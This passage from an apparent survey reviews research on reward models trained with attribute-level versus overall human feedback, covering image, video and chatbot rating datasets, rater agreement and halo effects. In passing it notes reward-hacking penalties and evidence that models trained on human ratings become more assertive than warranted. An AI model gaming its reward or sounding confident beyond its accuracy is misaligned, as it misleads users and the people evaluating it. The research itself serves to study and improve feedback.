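Collins and colleagues give four possible explanations for the results of Experiment 1. The human target may be flawed because it averages ratings made for different uses. The scores from PaLI and VQ² may not match how people judge the same attributes. The two-stage model may be too simple. Finally, the attributes may add nothing to an overall rating.

The agreement figures from Dutta and colleagues support the worry about averaging. They used a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement between each rater and the average of the others who had the same use in mind was 0.347 for phone backgrounds, 0.436 for presentations and 0.447 for T-shirts. Agreement between the average ratings for two uses was 0.293 for phone backgrounds and T-shirts, 0.302 for phone backgrounds and presentations, and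 0.458 for presentations and T-shirts. Averages should agree better than individuals do, because averaging cancels some of the noise, so the low agreement between phone backgrounds and the other two uses suggests that people really want something different on a phone.

One picture of a hedgehog was rated 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background (average 2), 3, 2 and 4 for a presentation (average 3), and 4, 3 and 3 for a T-shirt (average 3.33). Its single target score is 2.78, which indicates a moderately good image but does not show that it is a poor phone background.

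Still, averaging alone can't explain why the attribute models did worse than the overall-feedback model, since both had the same averaged target. It would have to hurt the attribute models more, which could happen if an attribute's effects cancel out across uses. Collins and colleagues mention a user who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a fun T-shirt. If photorealism raised the presentation score by half a point and lowered the T-shirt score by half a point, it would have no effect on the average. The average would then reflect a general appeal common to all the uses, which a network can learn from the embeddings but which may not be on a list of attributes.

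Inaccurate attribute labels are a more direct explanation, because they affect only the attribute models. PaLI may label a picture captivating when people would not, and the thresholds then remove differences of degree. The embeddings could also have favoured overall feedback. The image embeddings came from the first layer of a network built to predict a single aesthetic score, because Collins and colleagues had found that the alternative captured aesthetic properties poorly. Such an embedding may represent general appeal better than a specific attribute such as chaos.

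The model's structure can't be the whole problem, because the same structure did well in Experiment 2. But a rule with three checks is much simpler than human taste, so an aggregator that worked well enough for the rule might still not predict human preferences well.

The decision tree removes most of these difficulties. Its attributes are known, so a correct list of them leaves out nothing relevant. Its preferences are computed from the same PaLI labels that train the attribute model, so the preferences and labels are always consistent. It also applies one rule to every image, so its preferences don't vary between people or purposes, or change at random. The improvement from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2 could be due to any of these changes or to several together.

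Only the wrong-attribute model in Experiment 2 isolates a single factor. It shows that a bad list of attributes is enough to make a two-stage model fail, but Experiment 1 could have failed for another reason. Experiments that change one factor at a time would be more informative. One could have people label the same twelve attributes on the same images, with everything else as in Experiment 1. Another could have the models predict the ratings for one use only. A third could keep the decision tree and train the models on attribute labels with a known share of errors.

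The design limits the conclusion in other ways. Collins and colleagues used one architecture with frozen embeddings and trained it on binary labels of single images, although reward models more often learn from comparisons. They also did not train an image generator. In the side-by-side test, each reward model influenced one choice among finished images, which is much weaker optimisation than a training run. The theory of missing attributes explains why a difference too small to notice in that test might grow under stronger optimisation.

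### Later studies with human attribute labels

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added attribute labels from people, the main thing missing from earlier work. Trained annotators answered 3 million yes-or-no questions about 48,000 images and 2 million about 33,000 videos. There were 61 questions for images, such as whether the background was beautiful or the hands were free of obvious errors, and 64 for videos. The annotators' answers were about 89% consistent. An existing automatic scorer, rather than the annotators, assessed whether an image matched its prompt. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision-language model to answer the questions, then fitted a weighted sum of its answers to human choices between outputs. This is the same two-stage design with a linear aggregator, but with a far stronger first stage.

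The results for still images were mixed. On HPDv2, a set of human choices between images, VisionReward's preferred image matched people's choice 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, a model trained on overall choices. HPSv2 had some advantage because its developers also built the dataset. On a new test set, VisionReward scored 59.5% and PickScore, another model trained on overall choices, scored 57.6%. That set has 500 pairs, so the 1.9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

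On six-second videos the lead was much larger, at 72.1% against 62.5% for the next best model, HPSv2. But HPSv2 scores single frames and can't detect movement. VideoScore, which processes video and learned from human ratings on five attributes, reached only 54.9%. Models that used attribute feedback therefore had both the best result on these videos and one of the worst, which suggests that the model and its data mattered at least as much as the kind of feedback.

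The regression that combines the attributes reached 77.6% accuracy on HPDv2 when its weights were fitted to 200 human choices, and levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000. So once a model can recognise the attributes, a developer needs few overall judgements to combine them. Xu and colleagues found that a "yes" to each question went with higher preference, but the regression gave some questions negative weights because the answers were correlated. To make the regression more robust, they repeatedly set the negative weights to zero while fitting the rest.

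Accuracy also rose as they added questions, whereas extra attributes did not help in Experiment 2. The two findings are compatible because Collins and colleagues were adding attributes to a list that was already complete, and nobody has a complete list of the attributes that shape human preferences.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the image generator SDXL on three sets of image pairs, each containing 760,000 to 780,000 pairs. The preference labels came from VisionReward in one set, HPSv2 in another and people's overall choices in the third. Human judges rated the version trained with VisionReward highest. Experiment 1 did not include a training run like this. However, the VisionReward condition also used a stricter rule for choosing pairs. It kept a pair only if one image was at least as good as the other on every broad dimension, such as composition and fidelity, while the HPSv2 condition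 used the total score. The gain could therefore have come from either the attributes or the rule.

A separate experiment tested the rule on a video generator, using the same reward model throughout. When Xu and colleagues chose pairs by total score, the generator's alignment with its prompts fell from 1.733 to 1.697. When they required one video to be at least as good as the other on every dimension, alignment rose to 1.766, and the total score was higher too. The amount of movement fell under both rules, from 0.053 to 0.034 with the total score and to 0.042 with the stricter rule. Training was apparently making the videos more static, which a single overall score would not have revealed. VisionReward produced all these scores, so we can't tell from them whether people would see the same improvement.

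In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, and also scored each video from 1 to 5 on the same attributes. Reward models trained on the comparisons predicted preferences better than models trained on the scores, at every amount of data tested. Liu and colleagues explain that people can often see a difference between two videos they scored the same. Experiment 1 used single-image scores, so its attribute labels might also have done better as comparisons, although overall labels could have gained just as much from the change.

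Liu and colleagues found a further problem that may apply to Experiment 1. When a reward model predicts all its attributes from one combined summary of video and prompt, the same video can get different visual-quality scores for different prompts. They prevented this by computing visual and motion quality before the model processed the prompt. The network in Experiment 1 received the image and text embeddings together, so its prediction of brightness, for example, could have depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

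Image editing is a useful case because its two main attributes, instruction following and visual quality, often conflict. For example, an edit can look perfect but ignore the instruction. For *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored edits on both attributes, which gave more than 200,000 preference pairs. The annotators agreed more on instruction following (0.668) than on visual quality (0.597). The resulting reward model matched human choices on one benchmark better than GPT-5 did (65.7 against 59.6). The researchers then used it to pick the best 20,000 examples from an existing dataset, and an editing model trained on that subset scored 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the full dataset. This is good evidence that a reward model built on human attribute scores can be useful. It is weaker evidence that the attributes themselves help, because GPT-5 is a general-purpose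 judge that was not trained on these annotators' preferences.

These studies make it less likely that the two-stage design caused the result of Experiment 1, since the design can compete with overall feedback when people supply the labels and the first stage is a large model. They don't reverse the result, because VisionReward and its rivals differ in their base models and training data as well as in their feedback. A fair comparison would train one base model twice on the same images, once with overall labels and once with human attribute labels, with equal annotator time for each.

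### Later studies in which the attributes were known

Some later work does hold the base model fixed, but its attribute labels did not come from people. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate the technical quality of images. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.779 when it gave only an overall score, 0.789 when it also had to judge two attributes, and 0.798 when it had to judge four (sharpness, colour, noise and composition). With six attributes the correlation was 0.796, so the extra two did not improve it.

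This pattern closely resembles Experiment 2, perhaps because the situation was similar. The training images were photographs to which researchers had applied 25 known types of distortion, such as blur and noise. The main causes of low ratings were therefore known in advance, and Chen and colleagues derived attribute labels from the distortion types. Real preferences between generated images come with no record of their causes.

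Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, got their attributes from experts. Painters helped them to define 246 pairs of good and bad properties under seven headings, such as composition and brushwork, and an AI agent then labelled 10,277 paintings. They trained SDXL with three versions of this feedback and counted the bad properties in the pictures that it produced:

| Feedback used in training | Bad properties per image |
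|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 5.84 |
| One score averaged over the seven headings | 5.84 |
| A win or loss under each heading | 5.27 |
| The full set of attributes | 5.18 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the seven headings separate, and the 246 finer distinctions added little. The comparison with overall feedback is less convincing than it looks, because training on the single score left the count of bad properties unchanged. That training may have failed, in which case we can learn little from it about what a good overall signal could achieve. The same agent labelled the training data and counted the bad properties, so a generator could have learned the agent's peculiarities along with the experts' criteria.

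The easiest attribute of a generated image for developers to name and check is whether it matches its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning vision-language models to predict overall human preferences made them worse at counting objects and at matching colours and positions to a description. Su and colleagues added training pairs in which the image stays the same and only the prompt differs, so the answer can't depend on how attractive the image is. They took these pairs from existing visual reasoning datasets, where the correct answer isn't a matter of taste. The resulting reward model improved generated images on a test of complex prompts by 4.0% with best-of-$n$ sampling and by 5.5% with reinforcement learning. It beat HPSv3, a reward model trained on six times as many preference pairs.

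The remaining attributes are harder to name, and few developers would think to list some of them. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 portraits were edited along 40 facial attributes, at four strengths each, and several reward models scored the 16,000 results. It concludes that models trained on human preferences may have inherited a bias towards attractive faces, although some edits may have scored well because they came out cleaner. None of the twelve attributes in Experiment 1 refers to faces. If attractive faces also influenced the raters in that experiment, the overall-feedback model could have learned this preference directly, while the attribute models could have learned it only through proxies such as "captivating". The overall-feedback model would then predict the raters' preferences better, but a developer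 might not want a generator to learn this bias.

Laguna and colleagues study which labels are worth paying for. Their text reward model estimates how informative each possible attribute label would be and selects the most informative ones to collect. This reduces the cost of learning the attributes without lowering the accuracy of the final preference predictions. But the method chooses from a list of attributes written in advance, so it would not discover the influence of faces.

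Developers of large generators use both kinds of feedback. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward whose main part is a model trained on around 5 million overall votes. That model does not explicitly check images against the prompt, so the full reward adds one score for including what the prompt specifies, another for leaving out what it doesn't, and a penalty for known forms of reward hacking. The developers also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the preference model less sensitive to these superficial properties. The video generator in *Seedance 1.0* (2025) learned from three separate reward models, one for basic abilities such as matching the prompt, one for motion and one for aesthetics. Both systems use narrow scores for the properties developers can name and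 rely on a broader judgement of how good the result looks for the rest.

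## Experiments that ask people which features matter

Developers have difficulty guessing which attributes explain a person's preference, but that person may know. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore ask people what decided each choice. This literature calls attributes "features" and questions about them "feature queries".

### Three answers about each pair

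Suppose that the examples are two mushrooms. The person picks the better one overall, then says which has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and finally describes in words which attributes mattered. The model learns a score for each attribute and combines the scores with a linear aggregator. The first two answers enter a joint loss:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{overall}} + \beta\,L_{\text{attributes}}$$

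$L_{\text{overall}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on choices between whole mushrooms. $L_{\text{attributes}}$ is the sum of the same loss applied to each attribute's score. $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model learns from overall choices alone, and at 1 it never learns how to weigh colour against smell. Peng and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best.

For example, suppose the person prefers mushroom A overall and on both colour and smell. The model puts A ahead by 2 on colour but behind by 1 on smell, so with equal weights A leads by 1. The overall loss is only 0.31 because the model got the overall choice right. The attribute losses are 0.13 for colour and 1.31 for smell, so the joint loss at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.88. Most of that comes from the error on smell, which could not be detected from the overall choice alone.

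### Extra comparisons from unmentioned attributes

The third answer supplies more data. Linguists use "pragmatic" to describe what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. For example, if someone explains a choice by mentioning colour and shape, a listener may conclude that nothing else mattered.

Suppose mushrooms have five attributes and the person prefers A for its colour and shape. If weight, height and smell are irrelevant, the person should still prefer A after the method swaps any of these between the two mushrooms. The method can swap each of the three or leave it alone, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. One is the original pair, so the explanation yields seven new comparisons, all labelled "A is better".

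These labels amount to a strong claim. Let $d_j$ be A's weighted lead on attribute $j$, which is negative if B is better. A swap reverses its sign, so all eight labels are correct only if

$$d_{\text{colour}} + d_{\text{shape}} > |d_{\text{weight}}| + |d_{\text{height}}| + |d_{\text{smell}}|$$

The two named attributes must outweigh the other three combined, and training goes further by teaching the model to ignore those three. Each unmentioned attribute appears with its original sign in four of the comparisons and with the opposite sign in the other four, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when its contribution to the reward difference is zero.

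Now suppose smell did matter, but the person thought a pleasant smell was too obvious to mention. A's true lead is 1 on colour, 1 on shape and 3 on smell, and the other two attributes are irrelevant.

| Attributes swapped | A's true lead | "A is better" |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original pair) | 5 | Correct |
| Weight, height or both (3 comparisons) | 5 | Correct |
| Smell, alone or with either or both of the others (4 comparisons) | −1 | Wrong |

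One omission makes half the labels wrong, and half would still be wrong with more attributes. If A's lead on smell were only 1, all eight labels would be correct, but training would still push the weight on smell towards zero.

Peng and colleagues limit the risk by exchanging only the values that the two mushrooms have. Giving an unmentioned attribute any possible value would assume that it never matters, but someone choosing between two pleasant-smelling mushrooms has no reason to mention smell, even if smell matters to them. Swapping the identical smells changes nothing, whereas making mushroom A stinky and keeping the label could easily be a mistake.

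### Mushrooms, flights and 36 participants

The first experiment used simulated people who answered perfectly. Mushrooms had six attributes with three possible values each. The hidden reward depended on one, three or all six attributes, with two reward functions of each kind. Peng and colleagues measured the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom. The full method needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and learning from overall choices alone did worst. Leaving out either the attribute comparisons or the swaps gave slightly worse results than the full method.

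The gain was largest when a single attribute mattered, largely because more attributes could then be swapped. With one relevant attribute, a perfect explanation leaves five to swap, which gives up to 31 extra comparisons, compared with up to seven when three attributes are relevant. Two random mushrooms will often share a value, and swapping a shared value adds no comparison, so the averages are nearer 12 and 4. A model that learns only from overall choices has to rule out the irrelevant attributes without help, and in a small sample some of them will accompany the better mushroom by chance. Peng and colleagues report that the swaps helped with all three kinds of reward, which is surprising when all six attributes matter, because there should be nothing to swap.

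The second experiment used 20 reward functions over eight attributes of flights, such as price, number of stops and airline. The descriptions came from real people in an existing dataset, and GPT-4 turned each one into a list of relevant attributes. The full method again beat overall choices. But the four airlines are separate attributes, so swapping only one of them can create a flight with two airlines or none. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is harder for written answers, since nobody can simply swap the toxicity of two texts.

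Both experiments measure the amount of feedback by the number of pairs, although the full method requires several answers about each pair. The third experiment measured this extra effort with 36 online participants, 12 for each type of question. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of the six mushroom reward functions. The rewards learned from their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulation.

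People who compared every attribute, without describing which ones mattered, found the task harder (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than people who gave only overall choices. People who used the full method did not differ significantly from the overall-choice group on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). However, groups of 12 are large enough to reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in effort.

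The larger limitation is that participants didn't use their own preferences. The researchers taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness from a reward function. The study therefore shows that people can communicate reasons they have been given, but not whether they can identify the reasons behind their own preferences.

### When the list or the sum is wrong

The method also needs a complete list of attributes. Peng and colleagues had one because they wrote the reward functions, and Collins and colleagues had one for their constructed image target. A person with real preferences may name something that isn't on the list.

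The weighted sum is an assumption too. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion on bounciness, colour or size. An attribute's importance can also depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. A user watching it pass over a cold stove wouldn't mention the distance, and swapping would then teach a simple weighted sum to ignore distance even when the stove is hot.

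They address this by asking people in which of two situations the robot better respects one particular attribute, with "equally" as a possible answer. The robot learns from these answers how stove heat changes the effect of distance. In tests with simulated users, the method reached the same accuracy as a standard approach with about a tenth as many overall preferences, not counting the attribute questions. A study with 12 people found that they could answer such questions and that their preferences varied.

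### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know the reasons for their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

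Wu found a similar problem in preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the 200 switches. One person chose an answer that explained Lucifer's link to Venus, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

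This experiment gives reason for caution about explanations collected after the fact, but it tests memory as well as self-knowledge because the page displayed only one answer. Someone who can see both examples while answering a feature query should make the same mistake less often. Some people's justifications still matched their original choice. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

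People did much better in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices guessed the weights less accurately, so participants apparently knew something that their choices did not reveal. Accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that the researchers measured predicted it, so a developer would struggle to select good reporters in advance.

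The same study gives some support to the idea that few attributes matter. About half of the people choosing homes relied on just one attribute, although only 15% did so for films. A weighted sum with graded weights on every attribute best described only 40% of participants. This is weaker evidence against Peng and colleagues than it seems, because a one-attribute rule is also a weighted sum, with every other weight at zero.

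The two kinds of evidence are compatible because the experiments tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues described each option by nine listed attributes and had participants rate all nine, so participants had little chance to forget one. The stockings experiment involved an influence that hardly anyone would consider a reason. Generated images and text contain both recognizable attributes and influences that raters wouldn't consider reasons. A rater swayed by an attractive face may well explain the choice by the composition instead. Whether leaving out the face is an error depends on whether the target preference is the rater's actual choice or what the rater would endorse on reflection.

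### Treating a reason as evidence

An earlier method from robotics depends less on complete explanations. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred and which attribute was most responsible. The seven attributes included speed and distance to other cars. Their model gives the answer $f$ the probability

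$$P(f) = \frac{\exp(\kappa c_f)}{\sum_i \exp(\kappa c_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the difference on attribute $i$ multiplied by its weight, and $\kappa$ measures how reliably people answer. If three attributes contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1, people name them 63%, 23% and 14% of the time. An answer of "speed" makes a large weight on speed more plausible without implying that the other weights are zero. In simulations, completely random answers to the feature query reduced performance only to the level of overall choices alone.

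Basu and colleagues then tested ten people who were expressing their own preferences, so their experiment tests self-report more directly than the mushroom study. Each participant answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, participants chose the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time, which is a clear lead, though from a small sample.

Feature queries may also have made the overall choices more reliable. In a pilot study, people would pick an option that is better by one unit an estimated 99.6% of the time with feature queries and 83% without. But the algorithm had selected pairs that differed on few attributes, so the comparisons may have been easier. Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" also helped for the one reward function tested. After 40 questions, the probability assigned to rewards close to the true one was 0.8, compared with 0.6 when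 users had to answer.

### Newer work with stated reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written in free text, so it does not need a fixed list of features. In one test, a simulated robot arm must pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in training and always blue in the test, so a model that has learned to prefer red will fail. The method turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the model's internal representation. The part of the representation along that direction must explain the choice, and the rest must contribute equally to both options.

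With the colours reversed, a model trained on choices alone ranked 54% of pairs correctly, and Hwang and colleagues' method ranked 82% correctly. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, the method ranked 78% correctly. An adaptation of Peng and colleagues' attribute comparisons, without the swaps, scored 62%. Most of the benefit came from ruling out the other explanations. When Hwang and colleagues dropped that requirement, average accuracy over two tasks fell from 87% to 73%. In a different test with more varied reasons, a softer version that let the rest of the representation differ did better than the strict one. All the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments didn't test the effect of wrong reasons.

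*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulated feedback and compares six types across ten environments. Descriptive feedback, which gives a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions, generally worked best and held up well against noise. Combining all six types matched the best single type in one environment but did no better than average in another.

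Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did collect reasons from people. Their dataset has 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle's routes, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They also tried a penalty that discourages large or rapidly changing rewards and needs no extra labels. These are their results with the larger of two weights on the learned reward:

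| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by three blinded judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal with the judges, but the penalty alone helped more. With so few comparisons, predicting the reasons may have helped partly by preventing overfitting, which a developer can do without collecting reasons.

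For language models, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used written explanations from HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into a checklist. The researchers then trained a model to compare two answers and list its reasons, rewarding it only if its verdict was right and its reasons matched the checklist. The model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of judging, which was 3 and 7 points higher than a model trained on verdicts alone.

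The expert's omissions also affect the score. If the expert gave two reasons and the model lists another valid reason before them, its score for reasons falls from 1 to 0.58. The model then learns to leave out that reason, or at least to put it lower on the list.

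## How reliably people and models rate separate attributes

People who can name the attributes behind a preference may still rate those attributes badly, which distorts the weights that a reward model learns. Researchers usually check the ratings by measuring whether raters agree and whether scores for different attributes are correlated. Changing only one property of an output is a stronger check, because a change in tone alone shouldn't affect the factuality rating.

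### Agreement between raters

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a dataset of chatbot answers that shows how these checks work. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States to score 21,362 answers, two for each prompt, from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is how well the answer serves the user, and the guidelines also call it an "overall quality rating".
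- Correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy.
- Coherence means that the answer is clear and doesn't contradict or repeat itself.
- Complexity runs from words that a child would understand to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity is how wordy the answer is, given what the prompt called for.

At least three annotators scored each answer, and two more did so if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much better score.

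Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the same average when scores are paired at random. If these are 0.6 and 3, kappa is 0.8. Percentage agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. If two judges each call a random 5% of answers unsafe, they will agree on 90.5% of all answers, but their kappa will be 0.

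| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines, for example on whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence, and some came from filtering the annotations. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped answers whose helpfulness scores were still more than 2 points apart. In all, they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Many of those were probably careless, but others may have been honest minority opinions, so a new annotator would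 probably agree with the final scores less than the table suggests.

The kappa for coherence is low partly because coherence scores were high, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree about. Judging from the spread of the scores, two raters differed by no more points on coherence than on helpfulness.

### What a correlation of 0.943 means

Wang and colleagues argue that correctness correlates with helpfulness because nearly all the answers are coherent, so which ones are helpful depends largely on factual accuracy. In the original HelpSteer dataset, whose answers were less coherent, the correlation was 0.853. On this view, correctness drives helpfulness, and the correlation reflects what people want from a chatbot.

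The guidelines suggest that the two scales correlate partly because their definitions overlap. An answer gets full marks for correctness only if it leaves out nothing necessary and completes the task, so an accurate reply to the wrong question would score badly on both scales. The rise from 0.853 may also be partly due to the number of annotators. HelpSteer had one per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three, and averaging several ratings reduces the noise that can weaken a measured correlation.

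The remaining possibility is a halo effect, in which an annotator's general impression of the answer affects both scores. The agreement figures give this some support. If annotators' errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two scores could be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If kappa is taken as the reliability of one rating, this limit is about 0.79 for single ratings and 0.92 for averages of three, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The observed 0.943 is above both limits, so annotators who scored an answer too high on one scale probably tended to score it too high on the other. The true limits are probably lower, because selection inflated the agreement figures. However, shared errors could also come from annotators who were lenient or misread the prompt.

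All these explanations may be partly right, and the correlation doesn't show how much each contributes. An experiment could measure this by changing one fact in an answer to see how far its helpfulness rating falls, and then changing only the style to see whether its correctness rating falls too.

Correctness scores alone account for 89% of the variance in helpfulness scores, which limits what a buyer gains by paying for both labels. They predict helpfulness with a typical error of about 0.42 points, part of which is noise. The overlap also makes it hard to estimate how much each attribute should count, because in a regression on the two scores, the standard errors of the weights would be about three times as large as for unrelated attributes. Wang and colleagues chose weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.65 for helpfulness in their 70-billion-parameter reward model by searching for the best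 benchmark score, so those weights don't establish the attributes' relative importance.

The choice of weights matters mainly for the few answers whose correctness and helpfulness ratings differ. In one example from the guidelines, a prompt asks for a yes or no, and a full-sentence answer is rated 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness. The best argument for collecting both labels is that training could make such answers more common.

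More specific questions might be a better use of the money. HelpSteer2's annotators also ticked boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information, which the correctness score combines. These faults can relate to length in opposite ways. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Alibaba's medical question-answering system, reports that annotators tended to favour concise answers when judging correctness and longer ones when judging completeness. A single score for both partly cancels out these preferences.

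Such cancelling may contribute to the low correlation of 0.060 between verbosity and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues take that figure as a good sign, because a reward model trained on these scores should not learn that longer answers are better. Length could still affect helpfulness, however, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits and would also be near zero if people disliked both curt and rambling answers.

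### Experiments with human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had different people give the attribute ratings and the overall ratings, so one person's general impression could not link the two, as it could in HelpSteer2. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or an unjustified refusal to answer. Another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

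Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusals lowered the score the most, far more than factual errors or inconsistency with the source. The four types with no effect, which included harmful content, each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the experiment doesn't show that people are indifferent to them.

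This result may arise because people fail to notice factual errors, though it is often read as evidence that they care too little about facts. Agreement on factual errors was the lowest of all, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.94 for refusals. As the theory of noisy attributes predicts, poor ratings of factuality would make its estimated weight too small even if people cared about it a great deal. Collecting a separate factuality rating helps a developer if people notice factual errors but give them little weight in the overall score, but it won't catch errors that people don't notice.

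In the same study, Hosking and colleagues tested directly for a halo effect by showing raters some texts below a prompt that the texts did not answer. The mismatch should lower ratings for relevance but not for factuality, because the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. Raters marked the texts as irrelevant and did not report more repetition or worse formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the texts had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression made raters expect other faults. Some raters may instead have judged factuality against the prompt, despite the instructions. A sentence such as "it takes 20 minutes" can be true of one recipe and false of the recipe in the prompt.

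In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer confidently, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, which produced 1,500 more texts. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Complexity had no significant effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

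The design has two weaknesses. First, the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the main analysis excluded refusals. Second, the people who supplied the "true" error rates expected to find the effect.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, so a model trained on those ratings could well learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. At the same level of rated quality, it was more assertive than Command 52B, which was not trained this way. These were different models from different companies, so the training method is only one possible cause.

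The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has examined parts of the question in other settings. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), for instance, studied people correcting labels proposed by an AI system. They had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work, and extra pay for the best performers made little difference. If effort is the problem, raters will probably be least reliable on attributes that take time to check, such as factuality.

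*Style over Substance?* (2026) comes closer to the experiment on tone, but it uses AI reviewers instead of people. It compared reviews of scientific papers rewritten in more or less confident language. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 papers, confidence made a large difference to the reviews, while papers with native and non-native wording did equally well. Both results held when the experimenters shortened the reviewing instructions. Rewriting a finished paper keeps its content much more constant than asking a model for a new, more assertive answer.

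Irrelevant facts about an output can also affect model raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment that added one sentence to a rating task, stating that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed a business model. The famous names shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. A rater who is supposed to judge the business model itself should ignore who backs it, even though a successful investor's support may be weak evidence of quality.

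### Halo effects in model raters

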